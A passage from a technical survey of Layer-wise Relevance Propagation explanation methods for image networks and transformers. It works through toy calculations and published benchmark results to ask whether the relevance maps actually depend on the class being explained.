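| Uniform map | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

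(The published ImageNet results list the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 twice, with different scores, so the table leaves it out.)

The composite with α = 1 and the positive-only rule differ only in how they treat the dense layers. This difference raises μ_w on VOC from 1.486 with the positive-only rule to 2.664 with the composite. On ImageNet the gain is small, and it disappears without the adjustment for size. The composite then puts 69.0% of its positive relevance in the box, compared with 69.9% for the positive-only rule and 71.0% for Guided Backpropagation.

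Photographs with several objects separate the methods better than photographs with one, because a map that ignores the class scores lower on them. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant in boxes that don't overlap. If a map has no negative scores and is the same for every class up to scale, the shares of relevance inside the two boxes add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.5. Method B from the first section has shares of 0.5 and 0.33. Method A, which depends on the class, puts 0.77 of its positive relevance on the zebra when the target is "zebra" and 0.83 on the elephant when the target is "elephant". When the photograph has only one object, a map that outlines it for every class can score close to 1.

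This would explain why LRP-0 beats the positive-only rule on VOC but loses to it on ImageNet. Another reason is depth, since Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor result on ImageNet to shattered gradients in their VGG-16, which has 21 layers to CaffeNet's 13. Both the network and the photographs differ between the two tests, so we can't determine from the scores how much each contributed.

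### Coarse differences and fine details

Sixt and colleagues tested composites with α = 1 and α = 2 and concluded that the underlying convergence remains. On VGG-16, random relevance vectors stayed distinct in the dense layers under LRP-0 but began to align as soon as they reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the network's weights changed the maps, but the same image structure reappeared, only stronger in some places and weaker in others. According to Sixt and colleagues, the dense layers can change this coarse local scaling but can't make the lower layers highlight different details.

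On ResNet-50, LRP-0 protects only the single dense layer, and relevance still converged across the whole image in the convolutions below it.

The inside-box ratio can't detect the problem on VGG-16. A method scores well if it moves relevance from the dog to the cat, which coarse scaling can do, regardless of which parts of the cat stand out. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also take their maps to show finer information, such as the fur pattern that activates "tiger cat". If Sixt and colleagues are right, much the same pattern could appear for any class whose relevance reaches that part of the image. Comparing the maps for two cat breeds on a photograph of one cat would be a harder test than comparing the maps for a cat and a dog.

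In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) measured how similar the map for an image's class is to the map for a random class. On VGG-16, the similarity was 1.00 with the positive-only rule in every layer and 0.54 with a composite that used LRP-epsilon in the dense layers. On ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.70 with the composite. The composite therefore made a difference even in a residual network, although noisier maps can also lower the similarity.

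The same researchers tried many settings of LRP-gamma on VGG-13, a slightly smaller version of VGG-16. They used a separate γ for each of three groups of convolutional layers and one group of dense layers. The γ of the dense layers had the most influence on how similar the maps for two classes were. This is consistent with both the recipe and the objection to it, since the difference between classes comes mostly from the top of the network.

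### LRP-0 above the positive-only rule

The three-neuron example lets us follow a composite by hand. We use LRP-0 in the two upper layers and the positive-only rule in the two lower ones. For class A, the relevances from top to bottom are

(1, 0, 0) → (2, 1, −2) → (0, 8, −7) → (−7, 16, −6)/3 → (−20, 25, 4)/9.

The next table compares the result with the maps from a single rule. The last row shows how much A's logit falls when we set one input to zero and run the network again.

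| Class A, four layers | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 throughout | −112 | 49 | 64 | 225 |
| Composite | −2.22 | 2.78 | 0.44 | 5.44 |
| Positive-only throughout | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Fall in A's logit | −29 | 1 | 13 | |

The composite gives every input the same sign as LRP-0 does, and these signs match the effect of removing each input. But its scores are far smaller, and the positive-only layers distort their relative sizes. The composite ranks input 2 well above input 3, although removing input 3 lowers the logit much more. LRP-0 ranks them in the right order.

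The map for class B is (4, −20, 25)/9, which clearly differs from the map for A. With the factors per layer found earlier (3.61 for LRP-0 and 0.577 for the positive-only rule), the composite multiplies the difference between the two maps by 13/3, or about 4.3. One LRP-0 layer therefore offsets a little more than two positive-only layers. VGG-16 has three dense layers and thirteen convolutional ones. With that many of each, the example would retain only 3.7% of the original difference. Real convolutions mix positions more slowly than the example does, but the calculation shows how a long stack of positive-only layers can cancel the effect of a few signed layers above it.

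Reversing the order of the rules would give the same map here because all the layers are identical and symmetric, so this example can't justify placing LRP-0 at the top. In real image networks, LRP-0 is placed there because the dense layers at the top mix relevance more thoroughly than convolutions do.

### The threshold for gamma

For LRP-gamma in the three-neuron example, the threshold of γ = 2 follows from a short calculation. One layer divides the relevance of top neuron 1 into the shares

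(2 + 2γ, 1 + γ, −2) / (1 + 3γ).

The shares for neuron 2 are the same numbers moved one place. Subtracting one set from the other gives

(4 + 2γ, −1 − γ, −3 − γ) / (1 + 3γ).

The squared length of this difference is (26 + 24γ + 6γ²)/(1 + 3γ)². Before the layer, the difference was (1, −1, 0), with a squared length of 2. One layer therefore multiplies the squared length by

(3γ² + 12γ + 13) / (3γ + 1)².

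Because of the symmetry, each further layer rotates the difference and multiplies its length by the same factor. The factor equals 1 when 3γ² + 12γ + 13 = 9γ² + 6γ + 1, which simplifies to (γ − 2)(γ + 1) = 0. The only nonnegative solution is γ = 2. The differences between classes grow with depth when γ is below 2 and shrink when it is above 2.

The threshold is probably much lower in wide networks. Let P be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and N the total size of its negative ones. Without a bias, LRP-gamma treats this neuron exactly as the alpha-beta rule would with

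β = N / ((1 + γ)P − N) and α = 1 + β.

In an active neuron, N is smaller than P, so β is always below 1/γ. A γ of 1 therefore gives negative contributions less weight than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which converged in the measurements by Sixt and colleagues. A γ of 0.25 gives them less weight than α = 5 and β = 4, which still converged considerably on ResNet-50. A composite with such γ values in many convolutional layers may lose information about the class, even though the small example would keep it.

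Under LRP-0, where γ is zero, β grows without limit as N approaches P. Binder and colleagues used an intermediate version in their occlusion tests, equivalent to LRP-0 with β capped at 3. They chose β separately for each neuron so that, below the cap, the ratio of negative to positive relevance matched that of the neuron's contributions.

### Relative Attributing Propagation

A rule can also produce negative scores that have nothing to do with evidence against the class. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, noticed that the alpha-beta rule often gives the same part of an object high positive and high negative relevance, which then cancel. They wanted influential neurons to receive high scores whatever the sign of their contribution. Their method, RAP, has three steps:

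1. In the layer below the output, it takes the absolute values of the LRP-0 scores and rescales them to restore their original sum.
2. In each lower layer, a neuron with relevance R passes R to the inputs that excite it and an extra R · N/(P + N) to the inputs that inhibit it. Both amounts have the same sign.
3. It adds up the extra relevance in the layer and subtracts it in equal parts from all active neurons, so that conservation holds again.

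The subtraction can give neurons with little influence a negative score. A negative score in RAP therefore means the feature is unimportant, whereas under LRP-0 it means the feature lowered the output.

In the three-neuron example, the first step turns (2, 1, −2) into (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Input 3 lowered the logit for A, yet it now has the same score as input 1. After another layer, the map for A is about (0.35, 0.29, 0.36). Each layer after the first multiplies the difference between two classes' maps by 0.31, so RAP loses class information faster than the positive-only rule, which multiplies the difference by 0.58. These figures leave out the bounded-input rule that RAP uses at the pixels. Subtracting the same amount from every neuron can't restore the difference, because it changes both classes' maps equally.

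RAP outlines objects well. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, its positive region overlapped the object by 62.2%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. The positive-only rule reached 55.8%, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 reached 50.9%. But a map that marks the main object regardless of which class it is explaining would also do well on this test.

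Nam, Choi and Lee (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation*, acknowledge that RAP doesn't distinguish between the predicted classes. Their replacement introduces the class at the last convolutional layer, where it computes a map from the gradient of each predicted class, as Grad-CAM does, and subtracts the maps of the competing classes from that of the target. It then removes any unit whose sign conflicts with the total at its position, so that positive and negative relevance cancel less in earlier layers. In the pointing game on difficult VOC photographs, this method scored 71.2% with VGG-16, compared with 52.0% for Excitation Backprop and 63.4% for its contrastive version. Grad-CAM, which stops at the last convolutional layer, scored 74.0%, so most of the class information was probably available before the relevance passed through the convolutions.

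### Merging batch normalisation

A composite assigns rules to layers, so its relevance map depends on what counts as a layer. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes first merging batch normalisation into the nearest convolutional or dense layer, and the map depends in particular on whether this is done.

If the normalisation follows a layer with weights w and bias b, the merged layer has

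w′ = s · w and b′ = s · (b − m) + t.

Here m is the stored mean, s is the learned multiplier divided by the stored standard deviation, and t is the learned constant. If the normalisation comes first, the next layer's weights are multiplied by s, and the constant t − s · m is multiplied by the original weights and added to that layer's bias. This can fail at the edges of an image, because many convolutions surround their input with zeros after the normalisation. Positions near the edge then need a different bias from those in the middle, but a standard convolution has only one bias per channel.

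DenseNet, a network in which layers pass their activations to many later layers, is harder to convert because a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues move the ReLU before the normalisation and modify it. The modified ReLU returns its input wherever the normalised value would be positive, and elsewhere returns the number that normalisation turns into zero. The normalisation then comes directly before the convolution and can be merged into it without changing the network's output.

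They compared maps with and without merging on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Merging helped DenseNet-121 most. With the positive-only rule, the share of relevance inside the object's box rose from 0.53 to 0.73. Their faithfulness score, the average drop in the output as they blurred the highest-scoring regions, rose from 0.15 to 0.31. A composite of LRP-epsilon and the positive-only rule improved less, with the share inside the box rising from 0.71 to 0.77 and faithfulness from 0.26 to 0.33. On EfficientNet-B0, however, merging lowered the faithfulness of a composite with α = 2 from 0.29 to 0.20.

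Merging also tended to make the maps for different classes more alike. For the first composite on DenseNet-121, the similarity rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the merged maps concentrating more on the object. That is plausible for photographs of one object, but the similarity scores alone can't rule out a real loss of class information.

### Choosing rules by measurement

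One can choose the rules by trying many combinations and keeping the one that scores best, instead of following a recipe. Pahde and colleagues tested 2,592 configurations on VGG-13, using six values of γ for each of the four groups of layers, with and without merging. The best configuration was different for faithfulness, localisation and conciseness, but a high γ in the lowest layers, where it reduced noise, was better for all three. The γ in these layers also almost entirely determined how stable the maps were when the image changed slightly.

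Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, replaced the fixed grid with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far. They tuned the LRP settings for VGG-16 on 64 ImageNet images. Their best results came from using the alpha-beta rule in every layer, with a separate α for each. Letting the algorithm also choose each layer's rule did not consistently improve the scores. They attribute this to the large number of combinations, so the result doesn't show that mixing rules is useless.

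The tuned rule had a faithfulness of 1.46, compared with 0.086 for LRP-0. These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1. The maps that separated a French loaf from a wine bottle also don't prove that tuning restored sensitivity to the class, because the researchers subtracted the average map for all classes, as contrastive methods do.

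Two studies compare LRP rules outside image classification. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma, the positive-only rule and the alpha-beta rule on one fixed network and the same test graphs, so any difference between the maps must come from the rule. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) selects the most faithful combination of rules separately for each of three models of gene activity in single cells. It compares two sets of rules, and neither has the higher faithfulness score in every case.

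Faithfulness alone is a poor guide to class sensitivity. On VGG-16 with merged normalisation, Pahde and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.36 for the positive-only rule and 0.39 for the composite with LRP-epsilon in the dense layers. The two methods would score nearly the same in a search based only on faithfulness, even though the positive-only rule produces the same map for every class.

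## LRP in transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image classifiers, contain two operations that the rules described so far don't cover. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and layer normalisation divides by a number that depends on the input. Most of the rules researchers have proposed for these operations keep negative relevance, which makes the relevance map more likely to depend on the class being explained. But researchers usually explain only one output per input in their experiments, so they rarely test this.

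A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or small patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector. In an attention head, every token j has a query, and every token i has a key and a value. The match between query j and key i gives a score s_ji. Softmax turns the scores for each query into weights A_ji that add up to 1, and the head's output for token j is the weighted sum of the values:

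O_j = Σ_i A_ji V_i.

Each transformer layer has several attention heads followed by a small fully connected network, with skip connections around both. A language model outputs one logit for each token in its vocabulary, so each "class" is a possible next token.

Early work applied LRP to only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) measured the relevance of each attention head but did not propagate relevance all the way back to the input.

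### How attention and normalisation break conservation

In a ReLU network without biases, the scores from gradient times input add up to the logit. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed that this fails in both attention and layer normalization.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the features leaves the result unchanged, so the gradient along that direction is almost zero. The total relevance below the layer is

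Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) · Σ_i R(y_i),

where x and y are the features before and after the layer, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance is left.

If a token has two features, 3 and 1, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so layer normalization returns 1 and −1. It returns the same values for any pair in which the first feature is larger, so the gradient is zero and both features get a score of 0.

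Attention can cause the opposite error, because a token can affect a head's output through both its value and the attention weights. Suppose a head has a query of 1 and two source tokens with values 1 and 0, which also serve as their keys. The scores are 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73. Gradient times input gives the first source token 0.93 and the query 0.20, which add up to about 1.12. Ali and colleagues prove that the excess over the output depends on the covariance between the scores and the values, so it can also be negative.

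These errors were large in trained networks. For a transformer that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output it should have matched.

### Attention maps weighted by gradients

One way to avoid these problems is to use the attention weights as the explanation. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace how tokens mix. But the weights come from the forward pass, so the resulting relevance map is the same for every class.

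Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf changed this in 2021 by using the gradient of the target's logit. According to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024), their method weights the attention maps by a combination of gradients and LRP-like relevance before joining the layers. A later version dropped the relevance, multiplied the attention maps by the gradient alone, and kept only the positive products. This made the maps more faithful in layers that connect two sequences, but discarding the negative products leaves out evidence against the class.

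Rollout and the later version both use matrices with no negative entries. The positive-only rule makes explanations insensitive to the class, but the later version does not necessarily do so, because the rank-1 theorem concerns a single product of matrices shared by all classes. The later version uses the gradient to give each class its own matrix in every layer.

Both versions share some of rollout's weaknesses. They produce coarse image maps with checkerboard patterns, and they can't assign relevance to neurons outside the attention weights.

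### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues stay closer to LRP with conservative propagation, which treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Each head then becomes a linear layer, and LRP-0 distributes the relevance of each output feature in proportion to A_ji V_i. All of this relevance goes to the values and none to the queries or keys.

For layer normalisation, they treat the standard deviation as a constant. In the example with features 3 and 1, the first output is then (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and its relevance of 1 splits into 1.5 for the first feature and −0.5 for the second. The total is now correct, and the second feature gets negative relevance because it lowered the output.

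A program can do this without special LRP code by marking the attention weights and standard deviations as constants and then computing gradient times input.

To test the maps, the researchers replaced all the words of a text with placeholders, then restored the words from most to least relevant. If a map is good, the probability of the correct class rises quickly, which gives a large area under the probability curve. On sentences from film reviews, the area was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with the attention rule alone, 0.907 with the normalisation rule alone and 0.908 with both. On tweets labelled by emotion, the corresponding areas were 0.652, 0.675, 0.735 and 0.750. Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule.

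*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations did not apply LRP to the fully connected parts, in particular their activation functions. LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, but the plain gradient changes it if the function is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. For an input of 1, the gradient turns a relevance of 1 into about 1.29.

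### Passing relevance through the softmax

Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out why a head gave one token more weight than another. AttnLRP accounts for this by adding rules for products and the softmax.

When N inputs are multiplied together, each gets the same share of the relevance:

R_i = R / N.

For 2 × 3 = 6, both factors get 3. Gradient times input would give each of them 6, twice the correct total. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from a Taylor expansion and also from Shapley values, with zero as the reference. In an attention head, they combine it with LRP-epsilon:

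R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip / (2 O_jp + ε) · R(O_jp),

where p runs over the features of the value vector. The values get the other half of the relevance, and the same rule later divides the relevance of each score between its query and its key.

Between these two steps, the relevance has to pass through the softmax. For the scores s_i that belong to one query, the rule is

R(s_i) = s_i · (R(A_i) − A_i Σ_k R(A_k)).

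This rule doesn't conserve relevance. Softmax returns equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues treat part of its output as a bias that absorbs relevance. They treat layer normalisation the same way as in conservative propagation, and justify this with a Taylor expansion around zero.

The table shows the three methods applied to the small attention head from before. The last row shows how much the output falls when one of the numbers is set to 0.

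| Method | First source token | Second source token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.93 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| AttnLRP | 0.41 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Fall in output when set to 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 | |

Conservative propagation gives the first token exactly the right score but misses the effect of the query. AttnLRP gives the query some relevance, but both of its scores are too low because the softmax absorbs 0.27.

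The softmax rule also gives different relevance when we add the same constant to every score, although this doesn't change the attention weights or the network's output. In the example, adding 1 to both scores changes their relevance from about (0.10, 0) to (0.20, −0.10).

For the first three rows below, Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by removing tokens or image patches from the input and measuring the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant parts first and one for the most relevant first. For the last two rows, they checked how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer to a question.

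| Model and data | Conservative propagation | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 2.53 | 6.19 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, question answering | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, question answering | 0.91 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax explains little of its large gain on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. AttnLRP also used LRP-gamma in this network's linear layers to reduce noise, and conservative propagation reached 6.06 when it used LRP-gamma too. The gain on Mixtral is more informative because this model has more of the operations that AttnLRP was designed for. It sends each token through a few of several "expert" networks and uses an additional softmax to choose them.

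### Comparison with removing one token

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, to classify film reviews. They then removed one token at a time and compared the change in the predicted class's logit with the token's relevance.

On single sentences, the correlation with the effect of removal was 0.52 for conservative propagation and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When the researchers replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention in selected layers, skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers.

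They suggest two reasons. Softmax gives every token some weight, and relevance can follow this weight even if the token contributed nothing. The rule also uses the slope of the softmax at the current scores, which poorly predicts what happens when a token is removed.

Another problem is that the product rule's result depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, starting with 2 × 3 gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12, while starting with 3 × 4 gives them 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any of the three to zero lowers the result by the same 24. In a small attention network without softmax, You et al. changed only the order of multiplication, and the correlation between the two sets of AttnLRP maps was 0.79.

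Removing one token at a time is also an imperfect test. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing one may change the output little because the other is enough. The researchers also removed tokens cumulatively and measured the difference between removing the least relevant first and removing the most relevant first. AttnLRP scored slightly higher than conservative propagation on single sentences (0.83 compared with 0.79) but lower on the longer reviews (6.36 compared with 6.75). The advantage of skipping the softmax therefore depends on the data and the test, and the researchers tried skipping it on only one full-sized model.

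*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the balance between the two approaches adjustable. A language model computes an output token's logit as the dot product of the model's final internal vector and a vector specific to that token. The method propagates the token's vector backwards through the network to obtain a vector t_i for each input token i. The input token's score is x_i · t_i, where x_i is its input embedding.

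In each attention head, the method weights the path through the values by 0.5 and the paths through the queries and keys by 0.25 each. AttnLRP divides the relevance in the same proportions before the softmax absorbs some of it. A weight of 1 on the values would match conservative propagation.

The researchers varied this balance, and a similar one in the fully connected parts, on prompts about facts. Scores for input tokens were most faithful when the direct paths had 50% to 70% of the weight, while scores for attention heads and neurons were most faithful at about 20%. The best treatment of the softmax may therefore depend on whether the goal is to score input tokens or the network's internal parts.

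An evaluation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared the model's performance with only the highest-scoring tokens and its performance without them. For film reviews, the new method's combined score was 30.2, against 11.9 for the next best method. For question answering, it was 74.8 against 72.4. The main comparison included gradients and attention maps but not conservative propagation or AttnLRP, so it doesn't show whether the new method improves on those two.

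### Relevance for positions

Attention alone doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. Some add a position vector P_i to each token's embedding E_i. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that part of the relevance then belongs to the position, and that conservation fails if a map leaves this part out. They divide the relevance of the sum z_i = P_i + E_i with LRP-epsilon:

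R(P_i) = P_i / (P_i + E_i + ε) · R(z_i),

separately for each feature.

LLaMA models instead rotate each query and key in every layer by angles that depend on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as one factor of a product and give it half the relevance of the rotated queries and keys. They collect this relevance separately in each layer and add it to the token's own relevance.

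With LLaMA 2 7B on film reviews, the area under the curve for restoring tokens rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796. With LLaMA 3 8B, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions, but only from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next token. Maps of the positional relevance alone also beat AttnLRP on the multiple-choice questions, with 0.374.

The results for images were mixed. In three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, removing the least relevant patches first did less damage with the new maps, which is the desired result. When the researchers removed the most relevant patches first, the new maps did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

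The final maps add up only the positive relevance of each token. Negative relevance still affects the calculation up to that point, so this is a milder step than using the positive-only rule in every layer. But a user can no longer tell whether a token counted against the target or had no effect.

### One token or the difference between two

For a language model, the user has to choose a target token from a vocabulary of many thousands. Suppose the prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and the logits are 14 for "France" and 11 for "Germany". The table gives invented relevance scores for both tokens.

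| Part of the prompt | "France" | "Germany" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| "capital" | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Other tokens | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 14 | 11 | 3 |

In the map for "France", the word "capital" has the highest score. This word explains why the model predicts a country, but not why it predicts France in particular. The difference between the two maps shows that "Paris" determines which of the two countries the model favours. Computing this difference takes only one backward pass, as in contrastive LRP.

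A map for a single logit can also miss parts of the network that help the target by suppressing its competitors. If an attention head lowers the logit for "Germany" by 2 and leaves "France" unchanged, it makes "France" more probable but gets no relevance in the map for "France". Jantsch and colleagues encountered this in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. They switched on the model's parts in order of their scores, and the probability of the right name rose to more than 140% of its normal value before falling. They attribute part of this pattern to explaining a logit instead of a probability.

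Starting from the softmax gradient, as softmax-gradient LRP does, would include all competitors at once. But the target's starting relevance, p(1 − p), would be only about 0.001 when the model is 99.9% certain. Jantsch and colleagues therefore start from the logit instead, and suggest that a difference between logits could capture the suppression.

Ali and colleagues explained the difference between a sentiment classifier's positive and negative outputs to look for bias in how it treats names. Common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the result most strongly towards positive, while names that pushed it towards negative included "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan". They found no consistent difference between male and female names.

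*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* applies the same idea to transformers that classify blood cells by their active genes. It explains the difference between the two logits for four pairs of closely related cell types, where the types in each pair share two marker genes. The shared genes on their own had relevance close to zero, but together with the cell's other genes they often favoured one of the two types. A map for a single logit could not have shown which one.

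### Whether the class problem returns

The rank-1 theorem requires matrices without negative entries, so it doesn't apply directly to conservative propagation or to LRP-epsilon for transformers. Conservative propagation is gradient times input on a network with some parts held constant, so its matrices contain both positive and negative entries. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) similarly computes LRP-epsilon for transformers as the input times a modified gradient.

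Attention weights are never negative, but they mix only tokens, not the features within each token. Suppose a single head feeds the logits directly, with w_c as the weights for class c. With its attention weights A_i held fixed, the relevance of token i is

R_i(c) = A_i · (w_c · V_i).

The factor A_i is the same for every class, as in a rollout map, but the product w_c · V_i depends on the class and can be positive or negative. Even if the head gave all tokens equal weight, two classes would get different maps unless their products were proportional across the tokens.

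This doesn't guarantee clearly different maps in a deep transformer, because products of signed matrices can also approach rank 1. The output weights of all tokens may also share a large common part that doesn't affect the probabilities. This part would make the maps for "France" and "Germany" look alike, but it wouldn't change the difference between them.

A direct test for class-insensitivity would keep the prompt fixed and change only the target token. The main experiments with these methods instead explain the predicted or correct output and then remove parts of the input. This procedure can't detect class-insensitivity in language models or image networks.

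Achtibat and colleagues come closer to testing whether relevance depends on the target when they use AttnLRP to find individual neurons. They found a neuron associated with cold places that was relevant to the prediction "Arctic" for the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", and a neuron associated with sweets for a prompt about children and sugar. Switching off the first neuron and amplifying the second made the model place ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons influence the output, but they came from different prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that two targets get different maps on the same prompt.

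The single-cell study includes a model with many outputs per input, which predicts the activity of 128 simulated genes after a change to one of them. The true network of influences between the genes is known. Relevance from the changed gene to each output identified direct influences in the true network better than in randomly rewired networks (p = 0.001), but it didn't show whether they were positive or negative. This is weak evidence that the maps differ between outputs by more than scale. If a method conserves relevance, each map adds up to the predicted activity of its gene, so scaled copies of a single map could also rank the outputs correctly.

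Vision transformers are more concerning because the rules that reduce noise in them also weaken negative evidence. By the bound from the previous section, LRP-gamma gives negative contributions a β below 1/γ, at least when all contributions are separated by sign. *Playing the Network Backward* compared LRP-gamma with γ = 2 and AttnLRP with γ = 0.05 in the linear layers of ViT-B/16. The corresponding limits on β are 0.5 and 20, yet both methods placed 64.4% of their relevance inside the object's outline. However, on ImageNet photographs this measure is a poor test of whether a map depends on the class.

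The same paper adapts the alpha-beta rule to ViT-B/16. Like conservative propagation, the adapted rule holds the attention weights fixed and propagates relevance through the values. It also concentrates relevance on the strongest contributions and downweights tokens whose attention scores are sensitive to noise. On 565 test images, the adapted rule placed 71.1% of its relevance inside the object's outline. With the ordinary gradient through the attention block, the share fell to 62.4%, so holding the weights fixed helped here too. The unmodified alpha-beta rule reached 50.9%.

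The adapted rule was less faithful than AttnLRP. After the most relevant 20% of the image was changed, it scored 7.48 and AttnLRP scored 6.43 (lower is better). The adapted rule's maps also changed more than AttnLRP's when the input changed slightly.

Photographs from PASCAL VOC are a somewhat better test of class dependence. On 2,743 image-class pairs, the adapted rule placed 45.9% of its relevance on the right object. The best older method, from Chefer et al. (2021), placed 41.3%, although it had ranked behind LRP-gamma and AttnLRP on ImageNet. This change in ranking would make sense if using the class's gradient in every layer helps separate objects. But object sizes also differ between the two datasets, and the experimenters retuned the older methods for VOC, so only a comparison of maps for two classes on the same photograph could confirm this explanation.
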